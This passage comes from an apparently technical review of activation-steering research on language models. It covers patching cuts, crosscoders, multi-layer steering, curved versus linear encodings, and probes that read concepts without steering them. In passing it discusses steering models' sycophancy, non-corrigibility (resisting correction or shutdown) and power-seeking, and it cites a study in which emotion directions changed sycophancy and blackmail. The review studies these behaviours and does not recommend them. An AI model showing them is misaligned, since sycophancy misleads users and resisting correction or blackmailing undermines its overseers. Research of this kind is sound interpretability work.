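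The opposition started to weaken once the earlier layer's contribution was more than twice its normal size. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why some steering needs strengths up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. They didn't test steering vectors, and GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show this pattern, so it can't be the only reason that steering fails. The best strengths in *MoRFI* (2026) were lower, at 1.9 to 3.9 times the natural displacement in Llama 3.1 8B, partly because of how the paper scaled them.

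### Answers that return to the question

A model can also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every new token of each answer towards an unrelated concept, such as body positions. They set the steering strength for each concept so that first attempts to answer the question scored about 30 out of 100.

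In 7.4 percent of nearly 4,900 steered answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The new attempt was better in 3.8 percent of the steered answers. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1 percent of answers recovered in this way. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The steering never stopped, so the model must have drawn on something the vector didn't overwrite. One source was the text. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, more often than a steered model did. Once a steered model had returned to the question, its own recent words also helped keep it there, but they accounted for only about half of the improvement.

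The team also looked for features inside the model that were involved in restarts, and found 26 that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Switching these off reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate to 31.7 percent.

A recovery rate of 3.8 percent is too low to explain why a steering vector usually fails. But this rate includes only explicit corrections, so it would miss a model that drifted back to the question without comment. When steering seems weak over a whole answer, comparing the first few sentences with the rest could show whether the effect was stronger at the start.

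### How much of a layer a patch must cover

Patching the whole state at one site doesn't change copies of a concept at other sites. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes when a patch is certain to be enough. It calls a set of sites a cut if the output depends on the input only through the activations at those sites. All positions of one layer form a complete cut, provided the two prompts have the same length and their tokens line up. Patching all of these positions has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input, because later layers receive no other information about the input.

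The last layer's activation at the last position is also a complete cut, since the model computes the next token's scores from it alone. A single position in an earlier layer is usually a partial cut, so the output can still depend on the positions around it. In one example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer 2 of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

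A partial patch can also overshoot. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb together at layers 14 and 15 moved the answer by 120 to 122 percent of the full effect. The other positions still came from the original review, and this mixture pushed the model further toward the new answer than the new review did. This happened in only one of the seven models tested. A learned patch can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching, but for a different reason, which a later section explains.

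When a concept is spread over layers, a later layer may write it again after an edit. The later layer must compute the concept from activations in the edited layer, because together those activations form a complete cut. It can use information from other positions in that layer, or from parts of the edited activation that the vector didn't change. Patching the whole activation at the edited position removes the information left there, and patching more positions removes the information they hold.

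In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how little one position can hold. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They also made a second version of each prompt, with the answers shuffled among the examples. They then copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one.

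| Change at the last token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Copy it at that layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The 100 percent in the second row was guaranteed, because that patch includes the last layer at the last position, which fully determines the output. The first row is more informative. Patching only the last token at the chosen layer did almost nothing to restore the task. The task may not have reached that token yet, or later layers may have read the shuffled examples again and overridden the patch. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

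The steering vector worked only because it was so large, at 77 times the size of the natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. The task-specific effect disappeared when the team subtracted the vector a few layers later, so the model hadn't turned it into a lasting representation of its own. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well, so the success there is weak evidence that this particular direction mattered.

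In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state and write it down after each step. They could edit one bit of this state in one or two dimensions at one token. In one version of the task, cutting a single attention link removed 94 percent of the edit's effect on the next step. In another, no single component accounted for more than 24 percent of the effect. A model can therefore store a value in one or two dimensions at one token and still spread the computation that uses it over several components.

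### Features that last for many layers

Sparse autoencoders describe one layer at a time, so they can list a concept again at every layer where it appears. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one set of feature strengths from all layers,

f = ReLU(Σ Wₗaₗ + b)

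where aₗ is the activation at layer l and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each layer from the same f, using a separate set of directions for that layer. A penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. The length of a feature's direction at a layer shows how strongly the feature appears there.

In a crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weakened before and after it, often gradually. Many stayed strong through most of the model. Each feature's directions were more similar across layers than chance would produce, but they still changed considerably, even where the feature stayed strong. A steering vector built at one layer may therefore point the wrong way at a later one, even though the concept is still present and still linear there.

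Features can also split or merge between layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) followed individual features through GPT-2 Large. A feature that responds to praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17, but a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. A vector for the original feature would have no single counterpart after such a split.

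Many layers can carry a feature without building it together. Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer might produce the feature and the next might only amplify it, and their crosscoder can't distinguish this from layers building it jointly. Crosscoders may also miss some shared features. *fmxcoders* (2026) argues that the standard design learns each layer's directions too independently. Its alternative ties the layers together and randomly hides some of them during training, and it finds features that span more layers.

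### Adding vectors at several layers

Steering at several layers might move a concept that is spread over them, but the results are mixed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used steered text to train detectors of unfaithful answers, and found that weak steering at every layer worked about as well as strong steering at one. The best detector scored 0.692 with one-layer steering, which needed a strength of 9, and 0.697 with all-layer steering at a strength of 0.7 per layer. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

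In *First-Order Steering* (2026), steering at all layers helped some models but not others. It also failed to correct mistakes on medical questions (discussed in a later section). *CircuitSteer* (2026) argues for steering at several layers on the grounds that repeated vectors keep the residual stream from returning to its original path between edits.

A toy calculation shows both the appeal of repetition and the danger. Suppose a concept needs a displacement d, and each layer removes 20 percent of whatever displacement it receives. A single addition of d has shrunk to 11 percent of its size after ten layers. Adding d at every layer makes up for the loss but doesn't stop there. The displacement grows towards

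d + 0.8d + 0.64d + … = 5d

which is five times too much. Adding d once and then 0.2d at each later layer would hold it at the right size. If the layers remove nothing, every repeat is excess.

Steering several layers with ordinary difference-of-means vectors can correct the same gap more than once, because researchers measure each vector on unsteered activations. The vector for layer 12 contains the whole gap between the two groups at that layer, even if an edit at layer 11 has already closed it. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a related problem with learned vectors. An edit at an early layer shifts later activations away from those the later vectors were fitted to, so these vectors may no longer point in the direction of the intended trait.

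One remedy is to measure the remaining gap between the activations and their target at each layer, and correct only that gap. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that adding the sum of past gaps to the correction can cause overshoot, because that sum can still be nonzero after the gap has closed.

Too much steering quickly makes the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B. Only 20 percent of the answers were still coherent at a strength of 3, and only 1 percent were at a strength of 5. The paper didn't run the same test with a single layer, so steering at many layers may not be the whole cause. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) suggests that vectors for two traits can also amplify each other when added at different layers.

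Vectors made for one layer and vectors made for all layers aren't interchangeable either. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained both kinds to imitate the effect of a prompt. At the layer they shared, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, because the single-layer vector had to produce the whole effect and the other only part of it. A vector from the all-layer set could fail when tested alone, even though it works well with the others.

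### Telling a spread-out concept from a curved one

A fixed steering vector can fail when a concept has a curved representation at one site or a linear representation spread over many sites, but the two cases respond differently to other interventions.

| Experiment | Linear, spread over sites | Curved, at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the whole state at one site | Weak, or works in only one direction | Works |
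| Patch more positions in the same layer | Effect grows | Little further gain |
| Use a separate vector for each starting value, at one site | Still weak | Works |
| Add suitably scaled vectors at several sites | Effect grows for most inputs | Some inputs still move the wrong way |

The way the effect grows as the experimenter edits more sites also helps show how the concept is spread. If eight sites contribute equally, each added site raises the model's scores by the same amount, whereas if there are two copies and both must be off, the scores don't change until the second edit. Scores are more informative than answers here because an answer can stay the same while its score moves an eighth of the way.

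If patching the whole state at one site has little effect, the concept may be spread over several sites, or it may be absent or unused at that one. Patching in both directions, to add the concept and to remove it, helps distinguish these cases. When either of two copies is enough to produce the behaviour, adding one can switch the behaviour on, which patching an unused site can't do. The test can still miss a distributed concept. If the behaviour needs any two of three copies, changing one has no effect in either direction, and only edits to pairs of sites would reveal them.

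A concept can also be both curved and spread over layers and positions. Llama represents the weekdays on a ring, for example, but even a perfect rotation of the ring at the day's own token fails once the model has copied the day to the last token.

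## Are traits and behaviours that resist steering encoded nonlinearly?

Days of the week and squares on a game board have known values, so researchers can check a proposed encoding against them. Most steering experiments target less well-defined things, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), honesty, personality traits or emotions. Steering vectors for these often work badly, and some researchers conclude that models encode them along curves.

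### Half the inputs moved the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means vectors in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, mostly about a model's persona or risky behaviours. Each item was a question with two possible answers, and in most datasets the model answered with the letter A or B. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the model's score for the answer that showed the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. An item's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to the seven results. A negative slope means the vector pushed the answer the wrong way.

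Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. The slopes for individual items varied widely in every dataset, and almost half were negative in many datasets. Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors had picked up spurious factors, especially the answer letter. They had balanced the data so that each letter stood for the behaviour equally often, yet many vectors still worked much better when one particular letter did. That letter was B in one corrigibility dataset and A in one about self-awareness.

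Suppose a vector raises the score of the answer that shows the behaviour by 1 relative to the other answer, and also raises A relative to B by 3. Items where A shows the behaviour move by +4, and items where B shows it move by −2. If the items are evenly split, the average is +1, but half of them move the wrong way. A vector with no effect on the behaviour would also push half the items the wrong way, because almost any change to an activation favours one letter a little. A share of nearly half is therefore what one would expect from a useless vector, and nonlinear encoding isn't needed to explain it.

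Letters accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. For behaviours that hardly responded to steering, the team suggested three other possible reasons: the dataset was too small or too poor, the model doesn't represent the behaviour linearly, or the label covers several behaviours that the model represents separately. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other (rank correlation 0.77). This is consistent with all three reasons, since a poor dataset or an overly broad label would affect both models, and both may also encode the same behaviour nonlinearly.

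### What disagreement between examples measures

Braun studied 36 datasets of this kind in the same Llama model. Besides the agreement between paired differences, a second measure predicted how well steering would work. It is the gap between the two groups of activations along the steering vector,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Datasets with a larger d′ had larger steering effects and fewer items that moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent.

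Braun concludes that one vector is too simple for behaviours that the model encodes nonlinearly, but concedes that the evidence is correlational. Disagreement between examples has other possible causes, and its size helps to compare them. A single pair's difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

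Three simple models show what a cosine of 0.25 would require:

- **Several behaviours.** If a dataset mixes k unrelated behaviours equally and each pair shows one of them, the cosine is 1/√k. Reaching 0.25 takes 16 behaviours.
- **A curve.** If the differences turn steadily as one moves along an arc in a plane, they have to fan out over about 280°, most of a full circle.
- **Answer letters.** If each difference is the behaviour's direction plus or minus a step from one letter to the other, the letter step has to be about 3.9 times as long as the behaviour's part.

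The letters seem the most plausible of these explanations, because the two halves of a pair differ only in the final answer, where the activation is taken. They would also explain why Braun found that the distribution of the differences' lengths had a single peak in every dataset. Adding and subtracting a letter step at right angles to the behaviour's direction gives two groups of differences that point in very different directions but have the same length.

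However, taking the letters out of the training data didn't make steering reliable. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some instructed the model to show or avoid the behaviour, and the activation was recorded before any answer. With these prompts, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. Yet under each of the seven, between 29 and 43 percent of items still moved the wrong way. Agreement between examples can evidently rise without making steering more reliable, perhaps because all the pairs then share the wording of the instruction. The letters may still affect the test results, since every vector was tested on the same lettered questions.

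In the less steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along the steering vector, but two standard linear classifiers separated them almost completely along other directions. This does not show that the steering vector missed a linear code, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. With more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate the points under almost any labelling, including a random one. The classifiers would have to be tested on new examples to show whether those directions reflect a real difference between the groups.

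### Several behaviours under one name

Sycophancy is the clearest case of a label that covers more than one behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated praise for the user from agreement with the user, and split agreement by whether the user was right. For example, agreeing with a user that 18 − 12 is 5 counts as sycophantic, while agreeing that it is 6 counts as genuine. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

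They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from arithmetic problems and simple facts. In Qwen3-30B, the main directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. A vector built from an even mix of praise and agreement would contain half of each, so it would need twice the strength to produce either one in full. A vector built in an early layer would have trouble changing sycophantic agreement without also changing genuine agreement, however clean its examples were.

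Adding the praise vector produced more praise and hardly changed agreement, and the agreement vectors hardly changed praise. This is good evidence that the model handles praise and agreement separately. The test is weaker evidence that it handles sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. Before steering, the model accepted all the correct claims and almost none of the false ones, so adding a general "agree more" vector could only have raised sycophantic agreement, and subtracting it could only have lowered genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues saw exactly this pattern with their two agreement vectors. They got better evidence from a further test, in which each vector still worked after they removed the other behaviours' directions from it.

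All the vectors that worked here were ordinary steering vectors added at a fixed strength. The team doesn't rule out additional nonlinear structure, but it isn't needed to explain weak results from a general sycophancy vector.

Other researchers divide sycophancy by motive. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes three modes as hypotheses to test: keeping things warm, seeking approval and avoiding conflict. Each combines traits from HEXACO, a six-factor model of personality. All three include flexibility, so a vector averaged over them would keep flexibility and dilute the other traits. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared a sycophancy vector with HEXACO vectors in four small models. The sycophancy vector was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. These are preliminary cosine similarities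 without a steering test, and the similarity to extraversion could come from a lively writing style in both sets of examples.

### Steering in curved coordinates

*Curveball Steering* makes the most direct case for curvature, by building a method that follows a curve and comparing it with a fixed vector. The curved coordinates come from kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. Kernel PCA does the same after adding products of an activation's entries, which it handles indirectly through the function

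k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ

where γ is a constant and p is usually 2 or 3. For an activation with just two entries, x₁ and x₂, setting p = 2 adds x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. A straight line in the new coordinates can be a curve in the original space.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect activations with and without the behaviour, and use kernel PCA to give each one 20 coordinates. Call this map φ.
2. Subtract the average coordinates of the examples without the behaviour from those of the examples with it, and scale the result to length 1. Call it z.
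3. While the model generates text, convert the current activation a to φ(a) and move it to φ(a) + αz.
4. Map the new point back to an activation. No exact way back exists, so the method approximates it from the training activations. Call this map ψ.
5. Add back whatever the 20 coordinates failed to capture, which is a − ψ(φ(a)).

The result is

a′ = a + ψ(φ(a) + αz) − ψ(φ(a))

The last two terms are the push. It depends on a, so different inputs move in different directions and by different distances.

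The paper compared this with difference-of-means steering in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table show the rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the model chooses the answer matching the behaviour in a multiple-choice question. The last four show the rise in the score out of 100 that another language model gave to open-ended answers.

| Behaviour or trait | Phi, fixed vector | Phi, curved | Llama, fixed vector | Llama, curved |
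|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Curved steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones, with one tie. Curvature in the traits themselves would not obviously explain such a large difference between formats. The reason may be that showing the behaviour on multiple-choice questions means favouring A on some items and B on others, so the right direction to steer depends on the order of the options. This is again a product of two signs, which is the kind of term kernel PCA adds when p is 2. At least some of the gain may therefore come from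 the multiple-choice format.

A simple check would be to build separate linear vectors for the items where A shows the behaviour and the items where B does. If curved steering still outperformed them, the case for curvature would be much stronger.

The paper also looked for the source of the advantage inside the Llama model. It clustered the activations for non-corrigible answers and built a separate vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed well away from the overall vector and fell into distinct groups, so a single vector is a compromise between regions that require different steering directions. But corrigibility in Llama is also the only multiple-choice case where the fixed vector beat the curved method, so the different local directions did not make the curved method better. Here too, the answer letters could produce the groups, because the vector to the corrigible answer includes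 a step from A to B when the non-corrigible answer is A, and from B to A when it is B.

Corrigibility in Phi is the most impressive result in the table, with a gain of 93.4 points for one method and 2.1 for the other. This difference is hard to attribute to the nature of corrigibility, because Llama's result on the same questions was different. The two models may encode corrigibility very differently, or the layer chosen in Phi may have suited only one of the methods.

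*Curveball Steering* offers separate evidence that activation space is curved, but its measurement doesn't establish curvature. Small networks called variational autoencoders were trained to compress activations into a few coordinates, and the length of the shortest path between two points was then divided by their straight-line distance. The ratio was often far above 1. However, as the paper defines it, the path's length is in the units of the activations, while the straight-line distance is in the compressed coordinates, so a difference in scale alone can raise the ratio. If the network multiplied every coordinate by 3 when converting back to activations, the ratio would be 3 everywhere, even without any curvature.

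A test on artificial data is more convincing about the method itself. It used two groups of points on spheres of different sizes. Curved steering and the fixed vector did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, but as the curvature grew, the fixed vector pushed points further off the surface. Curved steering can evidently exploit curvature where it exists.

### Unreliable steering with linear concepts

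Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer the main rival explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They accept that every concept has a fixed direction and try to explain why the same vector still works on some inputs but not others.

Take one input, and a version of it whose activation expresses the target concept. The difference d between the two activations is the ideal push for this input. On the hypothesis, it is a sum of contributions from many concepts,

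d = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + …

where each c is a concept's direction and each α is how much that concept changes. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Most contributions therefore point partly sideways from d, and these sideways parts must cancel out, since everything adds up to d.

A steering vector averaged over many examples rarely points exactly along d. Its component perpendicular to d may strengthen the target concept, which then appears at a lower steering strength, or it may strengthen competing concepts, so that the target appears only at a higher strength or not at all. If d is the axis of a cylinder, the effect depends on which wedge around the axis this component points into.

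The difference d does not determine which wedges help. Suppose politeness points along (1, 1), caution along (1, −1) and formality along (1, 0). A difference of (2, 0) could then be one unit each of politeness and caution, or two units of formality. Two inputs with the same ideal push can therefore involve different mixes of concepts, and if the hypothesis is right, they can react differently to the same steering vector.

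The team tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part of a steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. If d determined the outcome, inputs with similar ideal pushes should need similar strengths, but across pairs of inputs the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The angle between the vector and d did help to explain how steerable a concept was on average.

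The missing correlation also counts against a simple curvature account. If steering fails because inputs at different places on a curve need different pushes, inputs that need the same push should respond alike. But the correlation could also be hidden by noise, since measurements of the strength at which a concept first appears in generated text are noisy.

Gao and colleagues also mapped the area around the axis for single inputs and found wedges that stayed in place as the push grew. In an example from Gao's (2026) slides, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, the prompt asked for crossword help and the target concept was C++ programming. Some pushes still led to crossword tips, while others produced an introduction to C++. The wedges are weaker support than they seem, because almost any smooth response has a side that helps and an opposite side that hinders, so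 a curved code would produce wedges too.

Linear encoding alone also can't explain why a steering vector's effect depends on the input, because adding the vector changes a weighted sum by the same amount every time. The hypothesis explains this variation by also assuming that concepts compete and that the target appears only if it outweighs the others. The model's response would then be nonlinear even though the concepts are encoded linearly. This is a real possibility, and if it is right, even large differences between inputs are not evidence of nonlinear encoding. But the 100 concepts were topics from text, code and mathematics, so applying the hypothesis to corrigibility or sycophancy is still conjecture.

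Inputs may also differ in whether the model encodes the concept at all. When Billa clustered the prompts where steering failed, the largest cluster held 30 to 90 percent of the failures, depending on the task, and its activations usually pointed against the steering vector. Billa interprets this as the model not encoding the concept for those prompts.

### Emotions and personality

Researchers have measured the geometry of emotions better than that of any other trait. Psychologists often describe emotions along two dimensions: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for these dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. They used Reddit comments to build a difference-of-means vector for each of 27 emotions, and fitted two axes to the models' own ratings of the emotion words.

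On these axes the emotions formed a rough ring, with joy opposite sadness, though the distance from the centre varied by 25 to 36 percent of its average. Fixed vectors still worked. On a scale from 1 to 5, pushing along the valence axis raised the valence of the generated text by 0.75 in one direction and lowered it by 0.73 in the other. Pushing towards higher arousal raised arousal by 0.50 and hardly changed valence, but pushing towards calm lowered arousal by only 0.16.

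Whether a multidimensional concept resists steering depends partly on what one wants to change about it. A fixed vector failed for weekdays because the task was to move every day one step around a ring, which takes a different direction for each day. Making an activation "more pleasant" means moving it in one direction across the plane, which a single vector can do from any starting point.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a different shape in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, a V with neutral text at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. This matches a common finding in psychology that strong feelings of either sort are more arousing. Choi and Weber describe the curvature as modest and say a linear approximation works well.

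Their method could exaggerate the bend. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier separated them, and accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Pairs that are far apart therefore look almost as distant as pairs that are much farther apart, which makes a straight line look like an arch. They got the same main findings with other measures of distance, so this is probably not the whole explanation. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt a perfect ring, because forcing text embeddings into a circle made emotions harder to tell apart.

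Choi and Weber also describe an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found linear directions for emotions, organised by valence and arousal. Steering along these directions changed behaviours such as sycophancy and blackmail.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) provides the best comparison for personality. Its method trains small changes to a model's attention layers, so their effect on the activations depends on the context. On a test of the Big Five personality traits in six models, it averaged between 4.92 and 4.98 points, while the best existing method averaged between 4.92 and 4.95. Both are close to the maximum of 5, so the test leaves little room for a nonlinear method to show an advantage. On AxBench, a broader test of steering towards various concepts, the context-dependent method scored highest in all six models.

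### How much of the evidence points to curvature?

Very little evidence directly supports the idea that traits and behaviours that resist steering are encoded nonlinearly. The emotion studies find some mild curvature, but fixed steering vectors still work. The label "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, which explains its resistance to steering better than curvature does, because those behaviours respond to ordinary vectors once researchers separate them.

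It is least clear whether corrigibility and power-seeking are encoded nonlinearly. Curved steering had its largest gains on these behaviours, but the results behind the claim that they are nonlinear are not fully independent. Tan and colleagues and Braun drew on the same collection of questions, and *Curveball Steering* generated new ones in the same two-option format. An artefact of that format would therefore show up in all three. Until someone repeats the comparison on open-ended answers about shutdown or power, poor contrast data remains at least as likely an explanation as a curved encoding.

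## Why do concepts that a linear probe can read sometimes fail to steer?

If a linear probe can read a concept from an activation, some weighted sum of the activation's entries carries that concept. Researchers have documented several cases where a steering vector still fails at the same site, so a failed steering vector is no reason on its own to suspect that the concept is encoded nonlinearly.

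How strongly a probe's success suggests that steering will work depends on how the probe was tested. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three levels in models that control robots. A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe can read it from new inputs similar to the probe's training inputs. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after someone edits the input to change the feature. It is steerable if moving the activation until the probe gives the new value changes the model's behaviour as the edited input would. At the weakest level, the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that concept probes often do this even when their accuracy is high.

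### Overthinking on medical questions

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu tried to correct a model's mistakes on medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of about 10,000 questions ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labelled any wrong ones longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". More than 99 percent of all wrong answers were that long, so the label effectively means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right, and doesn't show that its reasoning was too long. Another language model sorted most of the remaining mistakes into factual and logical errors.

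Liu trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each finished answer. One probe distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing "other". It correctly classified 90 percent of the other mistakes but only 34 percent of the overthinking, an average of 62.3 percent, where chance is 50. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers did better, at 81.5 percent.

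Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. A small neural network did slightly worse, and another nonlinear method raised the score for telling right answers from wrong ones only from 0.720 to 0.734. These results don't suggest that the model holds the missing information in a nonlinear form.

For each kind of mistake, Liu built a difference-of-means vector pointing from the mistakes to correct answers. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 new questions, using these vectors, probe weights, several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably raised accuracy, which was about 65 percent without steering. The table shows some of these results and a separate test that erased a direction.

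| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Add the vector for the kind of mistake that the activation resembles | −0.2 |
| Add such vectors at three layers | +0.2 |
| Add such a vector, built from activations at the end of the question | +1.6 |
| Add the weights of the 81.5 percent probe | +1.5 |
| Add the same weights at twice the strength | −3.8 |
| Add the average vector for all three kinds of mistake | −12.1 |
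| Erase the overthinking direction | −3.6 |

Only the three large losses were statistically significant. Nine further configurations in a Qwen model changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

The vectors did affect the model. The one in the first row corrected 32 percent of the wrong answers and made 17 percent of the right ones wrong, and each of these changes affected about 11 percent of all questions. Some answers would have changed anyway, because unsteered accuracy varied between 64.0 and 67.4 percent from run to run. Still, steering that was too weak, or an activation stuck on a plateau, would not explain these changes well.

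The 29 null results are weaker evidence than 29 independent tests would be, because the configurations shared the same questions and used related vectors. For the first row, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Steering also had little room to raise accuracy. Overthinking made up about a tenth of all answers when Liu sampled them at a temperature of 0.8, which makes token choice fairly random. Liu tested steering at 0.1, where the model already answered most of these questions correctly. A vector that corrected a quarter of the overthinking would have raised overall accuracy by less than 2.6 points, which the test could easily have missed.

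However, when Liu repeated the test at a temperature of 0.8 on 300 questions, steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer refusals on 50 borderline requests. The unsteered model refused four of them, and the best setting raised this to nine. Steering in the opposite direction produced between three and five refusals. This shows that the code can change behaviour, but the control used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of up to 6, while most of the medical tests used layers near 16 and strengths of up to 3. Steering with a truthfulness vector, using the same code, produced no significant gain. The controls therefore don't show that the procedure could have detected a modest improvement at the layers used in most of the medical tests.

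### Does the overthinking direction overlap with medical reasoning?

Liu suggests that the overthinking signal shares its direction with computation the model needs to answer the question, so pushing along that direction would disturb the answer as much as it corrects the mistake. The evidence is the 88 percent overlap from the first section, the 12.1 points lost by steering along the shared direction, and the 3.6 points lost by erasing the overthinking direction.

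The overlap is weak evidence, because of how Liu measured it. Take the vector v for one kind of mistake and the average vector for all three kinds. The specificity ratio is the share of v that lies outside the average,

|v − (the part of v along the average)|² / |v|²

and for overthinking it is 0.119. All three vectors run from mistakes to correct answers, so one would expect them to be similar. The ratio shows that overthinking looks much like other mistakes by the end of an answer. It doesn't show that the direction takes part in medical reasoning.

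Liu also reports a ratio of 0.999 for the refusal vector and suggests that the ratio might predict steerability. But a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.9998, and we would not expect it to steer any particular concept.

The losses are better evidence because they come from interventions. Erasing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, so the damage was specific to the overthinking direction. Liu concedes that correct reasoning may need this direction itself. The experiments can't distinguish that possibility from the direction being an error signal that overlaps with something useful.

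The 12.1 points may have a simpler cause. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that a vector built from a model's successes and failures captures a preference for one label if the failures are concentrated on another. Liu's vectors are built this way, and steering with them shifted answers towards one option, which then received 33 to 52 percent of them. If correct and wrong answers in the data favoured different letters, the vector would push answers towards some letter, which alone could lower accuracy. Balancing the examples by letter would test this.

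Timing may also explain this. At the end of the question, before the model answers, a probe could predict overthinking with only 54.4 percent accuracy, where chance is 50, so the signal develops while the model writes. By the last token, the probe may be reading traces of a mistake the model has already made, so the concept could be readable there without having caused the mistake. Consistent with this, the probe's confidence about a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

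We shouldn't expect much from steering when the probe misses two thirds of the cases. Even when Liu shifted the overthinking activations by the exact difference between the two group means, only 58 percent moved closer to the correct group. A small network trained to edit each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and the next section discusses how to interpret such gains.

### Reading middle layers with the model's own output matrix

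Billa developed a test, the Linear Accessibility Profile, that aims to predict such failures before anyone steers. It builds on the logit lens, an established technique that applies the model's output matrix W to the activation at an earlier layer:

scores = W · norm(hₗ)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling. Billa used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and counted how often the expected token, "France", had the highest score. This lens accuracy requires no training. For comparison, Billa trained a small neural network f to adjust the activation before it passes through the same matrix:

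scores = W · norm(hₗ + f(hₗ))

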